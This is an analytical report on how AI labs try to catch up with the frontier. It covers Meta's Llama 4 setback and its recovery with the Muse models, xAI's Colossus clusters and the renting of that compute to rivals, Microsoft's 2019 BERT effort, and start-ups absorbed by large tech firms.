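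### Why passing the leader is harder

A follower can learn from the leader's model and wait until training requires less compute. Neither helps with a capability that no lab has reached, because there is no model to learn it from. The follower's model can sometimes beat the leader's by learning from several models or through its own RL, but the further ahead it gets, the more the follower depends on its own experiments, and it has less compute for those than the leader.

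Epoch AI concludes that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot fully close the gap. If distillation makes its compute go three to five times as far, the lab is still short by a factor of two to three. An algorithmic breakthrough could change this, and Epoch AI stresses that its evidence is limited. A lab that saves money by copying old capabilities can spend it on new ones, which makes it easier to overtake the leaders later. Kimi K3.1 Pro briefly led GPT-6 Astra on one index, which suggests that a follower can get close enough to attempt this.

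The leaders can make it harder for others to catch up by keeping their best models to themselves or restricting them to chosen customers. Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed labs may also be able to run RL directly on feedback from their users. A developer whose users download the weights and run the model elsewhere never sees most of that feedback.

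## Meta: the failure of Llama 4 and the recovery of 2026

Meta could copy other labs' methods as freely as DeepSeek or Moonshot could, and it had far more money than either. In July 2024 it was close to the frontier. Its largest open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 129 on ECI, a level another company's model had first reached about a month earlier. The next generation, Llama 4, came out in April 2025 and was about seven months behind the frontier.

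### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Meta announced three mixture-of-experts models at once but released only two of them.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 16 | Released April 2025 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 128 | Released April 2025 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 2 trillion | 288 billion | 16 | Never released |

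According to Epoch AI, Maverick scored 133 on ECI, the same as DeepSeek-V3, which was released more than three months earlier. DeepSeek-R1 had reached 140 in January, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, scored 145.

Meta's announcement made Maverick look much stronger. It cited a score of 1417, good enough for second place, on LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model it released. The released version ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta had not followed its policy the way it expected developers to, and tightened the rules.

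Critics also alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions, which the company denied. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, later told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. His account supports the complaint about selective testing but not the allegation about the training data.

Behemoth was supposed to be the strongest of the three Llama 4 models. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed it to June and then to the autumn or later, because engineers struggled to improve it enough (summarised in Nusca, 2025, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*). Meta had never publicly promised a release date.

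### Behemoth was large enough

Meta said it was training Behemoth on more than 30 trillion tokens with 32,000 chips. By the 6 × N × D rule, that takes

6 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This run was about half the size of the worked example and would cost roughly $90 million at the same prices. At 40% utilisation, 32,000 H100s could finish it in about a month and a half. It was about 1.4 times as large as the Llama 3.1 405B run, which had gone well, and by the same rule about 16 times as large as the DeepSeek-V3 run.

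The true total may have been higher. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) seems to say that Behemoth needed three to four times as many tokens as Llama 3's 15 trillion, although its wording is unclear. That would put the total between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

Meta was not short of chips overall either. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab had slightly more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2024, though the estimates are uncertain. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored 142 on ECI in February 2025, nine points above Maverick. Too little compute is therefore an unlikely explanation for the failure.

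### Proposed causes

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published the most detailed explanation of Llama 4's failure in July 2025. They blame the data, two design choices and the way Meta ran its experiments.

#### Chunked attention

In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Chunked attention cuts the text into blocks and compares tokens only within a block. For a text of 80,000 tokens, ordinary attention makes about 3.2 billion comparisons, while chunked attention with blocks of 8,000 tokens makes about 320 million.

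The drawback is that the first token of each block cannot draw on anything before it. Some of the model's layers still covered the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think this was not enough. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and it needs access to its earlier steps. Other labs often use a sliding window, in which every token can draw on a fixed number of tokens before it, so there are no breaks. Patel and colleagues add that Meta lacked the tests on long texts that would have revealed the problem.

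#### Expert choice routing

A mixture-of-experts model normally lets each token choose its experts, which can overload the popular ones. With expert choice, each expert instead picks the tokens that suit it best. The number it picks is

N = K × T ÷ E

where T is the number of tokens in the batch, E is the number of experts and K is the average number of experts per token. With 128,000 tokens, 16 experts and K = 1, each expert picks 8,000 tokens. All the experts then have the same amount of work, which raises utilisation, but several experts may pick the same token while other tokens get none.

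This method also works badly once people use the model, because the model then writes one token at a time and each expert has only a handful of tokens to pick from. Labs that use expert choice therefore usually finish training with the ordinary method. Patel and colleagues believe Meta switched partway through the run and got a clearly worse model than if it had used the ordinary method from the start.

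#### Data and experiments

According to Patel and colleagues, Meta also switched during the run from public collections of web pages to pages from its own web crawler. The new text was probably better in principle, but the team had never processed it at that scale and struggled to clean it and remove duplicates.

The last problem was organisational. Teams at Meta favoured competing research directions, and nobody in charge decided between them. The teams added some design choices to the model without properly testing whether they helped.

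#### How good the evidence is

Patel and colleagues present all of this as their belief and name no sources at Meta. The table shows which claims outsiders can check.

| Proposed cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Chunked attention | The public code for Scout and Maverick uses it, with blocks of 8,192 tokens. That it ruined Behemoth is SemiAnalysis's judgement. |
| Change of routing during the run | SemiAnalysis only |
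| Change of data during the run | SemiAnalysis only |
| Untested choices and weak leadership | SemiAnalysis. The *Wall Street Journal*'s unnamed sources also said that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team. |
| Loss of experienced staff | Business Insider found in May 2025 that 11 of the 14 authors of the first Llama paper had left. |

The departures are the best documented explanation for Llama 4's failure, but they may not be the right one. Some of the original Llama researchers left in 2023 to found the French start-up Mistral, and Meta still built Llama 3 without them. The anonymous complaints are also hard to weigh, because executives who blame a team may be protecting themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said on the record only that the company was unhappy with the direction of Llama 4.

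Good small-scale tests could have caught the design problems and the dirty data before the main run. So if SemiAnalysis is right, Meta failed mostly at the experiments that should come before a large run.

### Starting again

Zuckerberg began asking outsiders for advice in April 2025. One of them was Alexandr Wang, co-founder of Scale AI, which prepares training data and tests for AI labs. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), Wang sent Zuckerberg a long memo two days after a phone call. In it, Wang advised that a lab needs few people but very good ones, and that Meta should be willing to start from scratch.

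In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Wang joined to run the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. At the prices used above, that would have paid for about 150 training runs the size of Behemoth's. Patel and colleagues saw the purchase as a response to Meta's data problems. The deal also brought in people from Scale AI's evaluation lab, which had helped create Humanity's Last Exam.

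Meta tried to buy Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, but both start-ups refused. It instead hired Daniel Gross, Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, and Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub. By the end of June it had reportedly recruited at least 14 researchers, most of them from OpenAI (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026, *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*). More followed, including Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung from OpenAI. In April 2026 Meta recruited three people who had worked on OpenAI's supply of compute, but one had left by July because of cultural problems in Meta's infrastructure group.

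#### Data centres

Meta's capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025, and the company expects $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026. Much of this supports advertising and other products, so the recovery accounts for only part of it. Witman reports that the finance director, Susan Li, warned Wang in late 2025 that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

To save time, Meta put some of its chips in large tents and did without backup generators. Its Prometheus cluster in Ohio links 27 data centres across six sites. Five of the sites are within 6 kilometres of each other, and the sixth is 75 to 80 kilometres away.

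Such distances limit what the chips can do together. A signal takes 1 to 10 microseconds within one region of the cluster, but at least 500 microseconds over 100 kilometres because of the speed of light in glass fibre. Kan and colleagues explain that Meta can therefore keep pretraining, in which chips constantly exchange results, inside one region and spread RL over many.

#### Tasks for reinforcement learning

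In late May 2026 Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to build RL tasks full time. It had also begun recording its employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. The recordings show what real office work looks like, which helps the engineers write realistic tasks and the criteria for grading them. After employees objected, Meta strengthened privacy protections and let them pause the recording for 30 minutes.

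Good tasks are slow to make. Mechanize, a company that sells them, expects each engineer to produce about one a week. At that rate, 3,000 engineers would have made up to 60,000 tasks by mid-October. Labs pay $5,000 for a decent programming task, so these would be worth up to $300 million. Few newcomers have thousands of engineers to reassign. Kan and colleagues consider this ability Meta's most underrated advantage, though Meta has not published evidence of how much the tasks improved its models.

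### Muse Spark

The new lab's first model was code-named Avocado. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported, citing unnamed people, that Meta had postponed it from that month to at least May because it performed worse than rival models. The lab's leaders had also discussed licensing Google's Gemini for Meta's products until their own model was good enough. Meta released the model as Muse Spark on 8 April, sooner than the report had suggested.

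Muse Spark was Meta's first major language model without open weights, though Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer. The Decoder reports that Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, with changes to the architecture, optimiser and data. According to labindex, a website on AI models, Meta said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with a tenth of the compute.

That claim is less impressive than it sounds. Epoch AI's best guess is that methods across the field improve about tenfold a year, and a year had passed since Llama 4. Maverick was also a weak baseline, since better methods already existed when it came out.

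The independent scores are better evidence of a recovery. Muse Spark reached 152.6 on ECI, almost 20 points above Maverick. The day before its release, Meta's best model was almost 19 months behind the frontier, and Muse Spark cut the gap to less than five months. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) placed the model among the five best on its main index.

Muse Spark was much weaker at long practical tasks. On GDPval-AA, the ranking based on realistic work, it scored 1427 to GPT-5.4's 1676, so graders would prefer Muse Spark's work about 19% of the time. Kan and colleagues wrote that on most benchmarks it trailed DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, two open-weight models released later that month. On ECI, Muse Spark ranks above both DeepSeek (149.2) and Kimi (151.0), although its lead over Kimi is well within the error.

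### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Meta released four more versions or models by mid-October. The table gives their scores at release. The July and August rows use Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* and *Muse Spark 1.2* (both 2026).

| Model | Release | ECI | Lag on ECI | Artificial Analysis index | Best other model on that index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133 | 7 months | 18 | not given |
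| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | under 5 months | 52 | 57 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 154.3 | 7 months | 51 | 60 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155 | about 6 months | 54 | 61 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | none found | unknown | 62 | two Claude models higher |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 | none found | unknown | 56 | 58 |

Artificial Analysis scores in different rows are not comparable because the firm kept changing its index. Muse Spark, for example, scored 52 points in April but 43 by July.

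Until August, Meta was improving about as fast as the frontier, so it was not catching up. In July, Kan and colleagues judged Muse Spark 1.1 about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months old, and none of SemiAnalysis's staff planned to switch to Meta's model. Even on an optimistic view, Kan and colleagues did not expect Meta to catch up before the end of the year.

Muse Spark 1.3, released on 2 September, was the first real sign that Meta was closing the gap. *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026) reports Wang's claim that the model was "competitive" with Claude Fable 5.1 and better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 62, behind only Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, which fits the claim fairly well. But that score came from a setting that only selected partners could use. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that on GDPval-AA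 this setting wrote 62% more reasoning than the next setting down, so some of its lead came from using more compute on each answer.

#### What Meta said about Muse Wonder

Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full on 12 October. Wang called them "true frontier models" (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). In Meta's own benchmark results, they matched or beat the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

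Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes the gain partly to larger pretrained models. Meta tested Muse Wonder Full and Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks similar to those in their later training and on unfamiliar tasks. Based on how Muse Spark scored on both kinds, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than its score on the familiar ones would predict. This would explain why RL on a weak pretrained model can raise benchmark scores without making the model much more useful. However, Meta compared only two models and chose the tasks itself.

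#### What others measured

The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder Full a score of 56 at launch, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). Another testing firm, Vals, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks and near the top on several other benchmarks (Forlini, 2026, *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*).

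Meta's models compared less favourably with others after Artificial Analysis made its index harder in late October. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives Muse Wonder 44 points on 9 November, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. The 44 is for the weaker of the two Muse Wonder models, so Meta did not necessarily drop from 56 to 44. But Muse Spark 1.3, which ranked third in September, now scores 37, below the median of 44 for comparable models. Newer models explain part of its fall in rank, and the harder tests may also have exposed weaknesses.

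Meta has done better with cheap models. Muse Ember, from November, scores 36 on the index and costs 14 cents per task, a third as much as Claude Haiku 5.5, which has the same score. Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per task. Muse Ember answers only 21% of questions correctly on a test of facts, compared with 35% for Haiku, but it usually declines to answer instead of guessing.

### Whether Meta has caught up

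Muse Wonder Full came close to the leaders on independent measurements in October. It was two points behind the best model on one broad index, and Vals's results also suggested it was close. An ECI score would be a useful second check, especially because the earlier Muse Spark models looked several months behind on that scale.

Keeping up is harder than catching up, and Meta has not yet done it. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra appeared within five weeks of Muse Wonder, and Meta has since released only the smaller Muse Ember. Its next large model will be a better test of whether it can keep up than another score for Muse Wonder.

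Kan and colleagues suggested three warning signs: a long-term deal to sell compute that Meta could not take back, the end of the team that builds RL tasks, and the loss of top researchers. Meta lost one such researcher, Tulloch, in September, though it had hired Metz from OpenAI only weeks before.

### Which change made the difference

Meta replaced the lab's leadership, hired new researchers, bought more chips, rebuilt its pretraining and expanded its RL, all within about a year. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed to the recovery.

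Meta probably did not need famous researchers for part of the gain. Muse Spark was a reasoning model, unlike Maverick. When DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from DeepSeek-V3, the ECI score rose from 133.1 to 139.7. A similar gain would account for about a third of the improvement from Maverick to Muse Spark. DeepSeek published its method in January 2025, so the old Llama team might have achieved that much if it had stayed in place.

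The evidence on compute is mixed. Meta already had more compute than Anthropic when Llama 4 failed, so extra chips alone would probably not have fixed the lab's problems. But Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus and credits the larger pretrained model for some of the result, so the new chips may have mattered more once the methods worked. Meta has not published the training compute for any Muse model, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the chips from that of the methods.

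How long the recovery took is clearer than what caused it. Meta released Muse Spark ten months after the Scale AI deal and Muse Wonder sixteen months after it. Meta counts fourteen months from the start of its overhaul to Muse Wonder. Meta started with hundreds of thousands of chips, data centres under construction, thousands of engineers and about $100 billion a year in cash from its business. A company ordering its first cluster would need to add the wait for chips to that time.

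## xAI: a very large cluster and a lagging model

Meta already had hundreds of thousands of chips when it began its recovery. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, started with none but got chips faster than almost any other company. Its models came close to the frontier in 2025 and then fell behind. In 2026 xAI began renting out much of its compute to competitors.

### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

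xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee. The first 100,000 chips were running after 122 days, whereas a new data centre usually takes one to two years. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, explains in its stock-market prospectus of May 2026 that the builders reused the shell of an existing building. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, adds that the site runs largely on its own gas turbines, so it depends less on the local grid.

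By September 2025 Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100 and H200 chips and 30,000 of the newer GB200s. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) called it the largest single cluster in full operation, leaving aside Google, which trains across several data centres. If each GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s, the chips are equivalent to 275,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts the total at 276,000 and estimates the site's power at 340 megawatts and its cost at $12.9 billion.

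Colossus 2 mainly uses Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that before April 2026 it had the equivalent of 278,000 H100s, which matched Colossus 1's computing capacity with about 30% less power.

The table's figures come from SpaceX's prospectus. The AI division includes the social network X, so not all of the division's losses came from Grok, xAI's family of models.

| Period | Power capacity at the end | Capital spending on AI | Operating loss of the AI division |
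|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.3 gigawatts | $5.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 2025 | 0.8 gigawatts | $12.7 billion | $6.4 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 1.0 gigawatts | $7.7 billion | $2.5 billion |

SpaceX says it was the first company with a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", meaning that all the chips can work together on one model. Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites total less than 0.6 gigawatts in early 2026. SpaceX counts nameplate capacity, which may include equipment that was not yet in use.

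### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and an early version took first place on LMArena. Grok 4 followed in July and was only 0.6 ECI points below the best model of the time, well within the error of the index. For a two-year-old company, this was a remarkable result.

The prospectus similarly states that Grok reached frontier-level scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, within two years of its first release, faster than other leading developers had reported. This is weaker evidence than the ECI score because it rests on a single benchmark. A follower should also need less time, since other labs have already shown which methods work.

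Many people attribute these results to the amount of compute xAI used rather than to good methods. Its cluster was large enough for that. In three months at 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100s can perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, six times the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. But xAI has not published how much compute either model took, and the comparison with Anthropic's models is a little unfair because methods improved between the two sets of models.

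xAI built computing capacity faster than its competitors, but this did not keep its models near the frontier. Its power capacity grew from 0.4 gigawatts in mid-2025 to 1.0 in March 2026. In April 2026, Grok 4.3 Beta was 9.4 ECI points behind the best model, or about eight months of progress at the recent pace. Grok 4.6 reduced the gap to 6.3 points in August.

### Departures, a merger and the purchase of Cursor

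xAI lost many of its senior people during this period. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025. Two other founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left in February 2026, by which time about half of the original twelve had gone. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues were already writing of a "talent exodus" in September 2025. The departures fit the decline after Grok 4, but they could be a result of xAI's problems as well as a cause.

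SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026. In March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it completely, according to *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026). Pearl also cites a Bloomberg report that xAI's staff often used Anthropic's Claude for programming.

SpaceX then tried to buy some of what xAI lacked. In April it signed an agreement with Cursor, which makes a popular AI programming tool. SpaceX would supply compute and could buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. If it decided not to buy the company, it would owe Cursor $10 billion in fees. The prospectus says that Cursor's records of how programmers work with AI, including their requests and corrections, could help train Grok.

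SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. The $60 billion price was more than twice the AI division's capital spending from the start of 2024 to March 2026. Musk told Cursor's staff that month that xAI had "fallen behind" and needed their help to catch up, according to five unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Forty-five employees had left Cursor since April, although its total headcount had grown.

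### The trouble with joining the sites

Bloomberg reported in June that SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three data-centre campuses at once. 凤凰网's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, describes three obstacles: the distance between the sites, the age of the network and the mixture of chips.

Colossus 1 is more than 10 miles (16 kilometres) from the other two sites. Light takes at least 80 microseconds to travel that far through glass fibre, whereas signals take 1 to 10 microseconds within one region of Meta's Prometheus cluster. Older network equipment at Colossus 1 made the delays worse.

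Colossus 1 also mixes several generations of Nvidia chips, so the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones. Suppose xAI had divided the work equally between all the chips at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2:

| | Chips | H100-equivalents | Useful capacity if every chip runs at H100 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 230,000 | 276,000 | 230,000 |
| Colossus 2, early 2026 | about 111,000 | 278,000 | 111,000 |
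| Both | 341,000 | 554,000 | 341,000 |

Together, the sites would do only 23% more work than Colossus 2 alone, even with a perfect network. Engineers can reduce this loss by giving slower chips less to do, but the delays between sites would remain. SpaceX reportedly decided it would earn more by renting out Colossus 1 than by fixing it.

The mixture comes partly from buying chips in stages. This lets a lab start sooner, but the chips may not work well together as one cluster.

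The report relies on unnamed sources, and SpaceX did not comment. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) concludes that the company could not make the site work for its own models. That seems too strong, since xAI released Grok 4 when Colossus 1 was its only very large site. The reported problems mainly concern connecting Colossus 1 to xAI's other sites.

### Renting to competitors

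Anthropic was short of compute in spring 2026 and had limited its subscribers' use at busy times. In May it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. The companies first announced that Anthropic would use all of Colossus 1. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by measuredai, reports that the full contract covered about 325,000 chips across both sites.

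Other customers followed, and Anthropic signed larger agreements. IT之家 reports the later terms from Anthropic's prospectus, and Wccftech reports the rent for Reflection AI, the start-up that trained Beam.

| Customer | Chips | Monthly payment | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms of May 2026 | about 325,000 | $1.25 billion | to May 2029 |
| Anthropic, terms by October 2026 | not given | about $3.1 billion after full delivery in December | into 2029 |
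| Google | about 110,000 | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Reflection AI | GB300s at Colossus 2, number not given | $150 million | from July 2026 |

Anthropic's payments could reach $120.5 billion, but neither company has committed to the full amount. The initial fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Messages that circulated on X in November claimed that Anthropic would not continue beyond the middle of 2027, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. 字母榜 reports that Musk said he would be happy to take the compute back but expected Anthropic to want more.

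With the rentals, SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the company's rocket and satellite businesses combined. One customer, which press reports identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of the whole company's revenue. These figures imply that Anthropic paid at most about $5.2 billion, which would be around half of what it spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter.

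### Ten days for a large training run

The FLOP formula gives an idea of what xAI could do with one of its sites. For 300,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 ÷ (300,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 843,000 seconds, or 9.8 days.

Colossus 1 and the early Colossus 2 were slightly smaller than this, so either would take about ten and a half days. At 10% utilisation, the 300,000 would take 39 days. xAI therefore had more than enough compute for a final training run like those that produced most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

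The calculation leaves out the experiments before the run. If total R&D compute is 4.4 to 10 times the final run, as at the three companies Epoch AI studied, the whole programme would occupy the cluster for 43 to 98 days, still well under a year. But those multiples are for spending, and experiments often use chips less efficiently. The larger run that Nesov expects from Anthropic, at 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, would take almost five months.

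The ten-day estimate also assumes that all the chips can work on one model, which xAI had trouble achieving. It doesn't account for data quality, because a cluster performs the same number of operations whether the data are good or bad. It also excludes the time needed to find the training recipe.

### Whether compute was enough

xAI is often used as an example of a company that had the most compute and still fell behind. It did have the largest single cluster for a time, but it never had the most compute in total. At the end of 2025 it had only about a third as much as OpenAI and half as much as Anthropic.

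The timing somewhat supports the idea that xAI had too little compute. At the end of 2024, xAI had about as much compute as Anthropic, and in the summer of 2025 Grok 4 almost matched the best model. Anthropic's compute then grew much faster than xAI's, and xAI fell behind.

But a lab with many customers has less compute left for research. About 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to R&D. If the same share of its chips did, it had roughly 0.7 million H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of the year. xAI had about 0.62 million in total, so it could have come close if it had used nearly all of them for research. It also had to serve Grok, which had 117 million monthly users by March 2026, so the amount left for research was lower.

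A moderate disadvantage of this kind probably does not explain a lag of about six months. Moonshot was only 64 days behind when it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, although the leaders have far more compute than open labs such as Moonshot. The comparison is rough because the two lags come from different indexes, but it suggests that xAI's methods or organisation were a larger problem than the number of its chips. Musk's remarks about rebuilding the company also imply this.

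#### What the rental says about Grok

xAI may have rented out the chips because it had no good use for them, or because the price was so high. Google's payment works out at about $11.50 per chip-hour, well above the $6.62 and $8.92 that two indexes gave for Nvidia's B200 in December, but it also covers processors, memory and other equipment. Alderson calculates that the original Anthropic and Google contracts would pay back the roughly $40 billion cost of the data centres in about 18 months, before running costs and depreciation.

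SpaceX also had a reason to show investors more revenue before it went public in June. Google, a major shareholder, could gain from a higher valuation. 卜 reports in *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释* that critics called the price too high and suspected circular financing, in which companies support one another's sales and valuations. Alderson thinks financial motives, a real shortage of compute and SpaceX's talent for building data centres all played a part.

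Weak demand for Grok may help explain why SpaceX rented out its chips. Alderson suspects that demand was well below xAI's projections. High prices don't fully explain the decision, because Anthropic and Google faced the same market and rented more chips. They evidently expected to gain more from each chip than SpaceX could with Grok. The problems at Colossus 1 don't fully explain it either, since SpaceX also rented out newer chips at Colossus 2.

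Musk himself gave employees a similar explanation, according to IT之家's summary of a *New York Times* report. He said the company was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in AI research and could earn more by renting compute to competitors than by using all of it for its own products. In August he had briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He required some of them to justify their chip use every week and warned that anyone who wasted chips could lose their job.

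### Cuts in November and the wait for Grok 5

In November 2026 SpaceX laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its tool for making images and video. The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* describes them as most of the team. The cuts may free some chips for SpaceX's main language model, and they do not show that the company is giving up on that model. SpaceX's finance chief had said in June that the company was not abandoning its own AI services.

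SpaceX is also still building. In November it announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas. But The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* reports that Musk has put rocket engineers in charge of the data centres and their approach is very different from the rush to build the first ones.

The next test of xAI's own research is Grok 5. The May prospectus said that SpaceX was already training it at Colossus 2. At 40% utilisation, the site's early 2026 capacity could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in six months. The long wait may therefore mean that the model is very large, but SpaceX may also have had to restart the run, used only part of the site or disliked the results.

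On 10 November 2026 Musk said that Grok 4.8, then unreleased, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months (*Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, International Business Times UK, November 2026). As of early December, that deadline had not passed. Even if Grok 5 does pass Opus 5.5, it may not be at the frontier, because Anthropic had already released the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 when Musk made the prediction.

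## Other well-funded attempts: Inflection, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and newer start-ups

Meta and xAI were trying to match chatbots that already had millions of users. Microsoft had the same difficulty in 2019, when models were tiny by today's standards.

### Microsoft's six months with BERT

On 12 June 2019 Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, emailed Bill Gates and the chief executive, Satya Nadella. The email became public years later in the US government's antitrust case against Google, according to *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)* (Andrews, 2026).

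Scott (2019), in *Thoughts on OpenAI*, described Microsoft's attempt to copy BERT-large, a language model from Google. Microsoft knew the design but still needed about six months to train the model, because its computing infrastructure was not good enough. Google had BERT for at least six months before that, which gave it a year to put the model into its products and start on larger ones. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

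Microsoft could afford the compute, but it lacked the systems for training across many chips and enough people who had used such systems. BERT-large had 340 million parameters, and Google trained it on about 130 billion tokens, counting repeats. By the 6 × N × D rule, that takes 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which would cost less than $500 at the prices in the worked example. Chips were slower in 2019, so training cost more then, but Microsoft could have paid many times that amount. Scott wrote that the company's core deep learning teams were very small and would have to learn how to scale up even if they got more resources.

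Scott was arguing for a deal with OpenAI, so he had a reason to stress the gap, but he was writing privately to people who could check what he said. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief the same day, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the next month.

Nadella also wrote that the infrastructure staff would have to deliver, and they seem to have done so. In February 2020 Microsoft presented Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion parameters, 50 times as many as BERT-large. It was the largest published language model until OpenAI's GPT-3 a few months later. So a rich company could fix its training systems in under a year, at least at the scale of 2020.

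### Three start-ups that sold their teams

Between March and August 2024, three start-ups that trained their own large models lost their leaders to big technology companies. In each deal, the buyer hired the founders and many of the staff, and paid the start-up for a licence to its technology. The investors got money back, and the start-up carried on with the remaining staff. Andrews notes that the US Justice Department has looked into whether Google's deal with Character.AI was really an acquisition.

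| Start-up | Money raised | Buyer | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | about $1.5 billion | Microsoft, March 2024 | about $650 million |
| Adept | about $415 million | Amazon, June 2024 | about $330 million |
| Character.AI | about $190 million | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion |

Inflection had the most money and compute of the three. Its founders included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Karén Simonyan, one of DeepMind's leading researchers. The company trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100s, using about 10^25 FLOP, and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s. On 7 March 2024 it announced Inflection-2.5, which by its own tests reached 94% of GPT-4's performance with 40% of the training compute. GPT-4 was then almost a year old, so Inflection was about a year behind. Twelve days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several colleagues,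 and most of the other staff followed. Inflection then turned to selling AI to businesses.

Adept wanted to build AI that could operate office software. Two of its best-known founders, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, who had helped invent the Transformer, left early to start another company. When the chief executive, David Luan, moved to Amazon, Adept said that to keep building its own large models, it would have had to devote a lot of attention to raising money.

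Character.AI let people talk to invented characters and had millions of users. After Noam Shazeer returned to Google, Character.AI said it would rely more on other developers' models.

### Why a good model did not pay for the next one

By early 2024, Inflection had raised $1.5 billion, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP, like Inflection-2's, was a small expense. A run ten times as large would have matched the worked example, whose full R&D programme cost $0.8 billion to $1.8 billion, and chips were also more expensive to rent in 2024. To train one more model at that scale, Inflection would therefore have had to raise about as much again as it had in its whole history.

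Inflection had little income to show investors. Its chatbot, Pi, had about six million monthly users but was free. A model is also worse collateral than a factory, because it soon loses its value as others match it for less money. In July 2024, four months after Inflection-2.5 came out, Meta gave away the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which was as good as the original GPT-4, so few customers would then pay much for a slightly weaker model.

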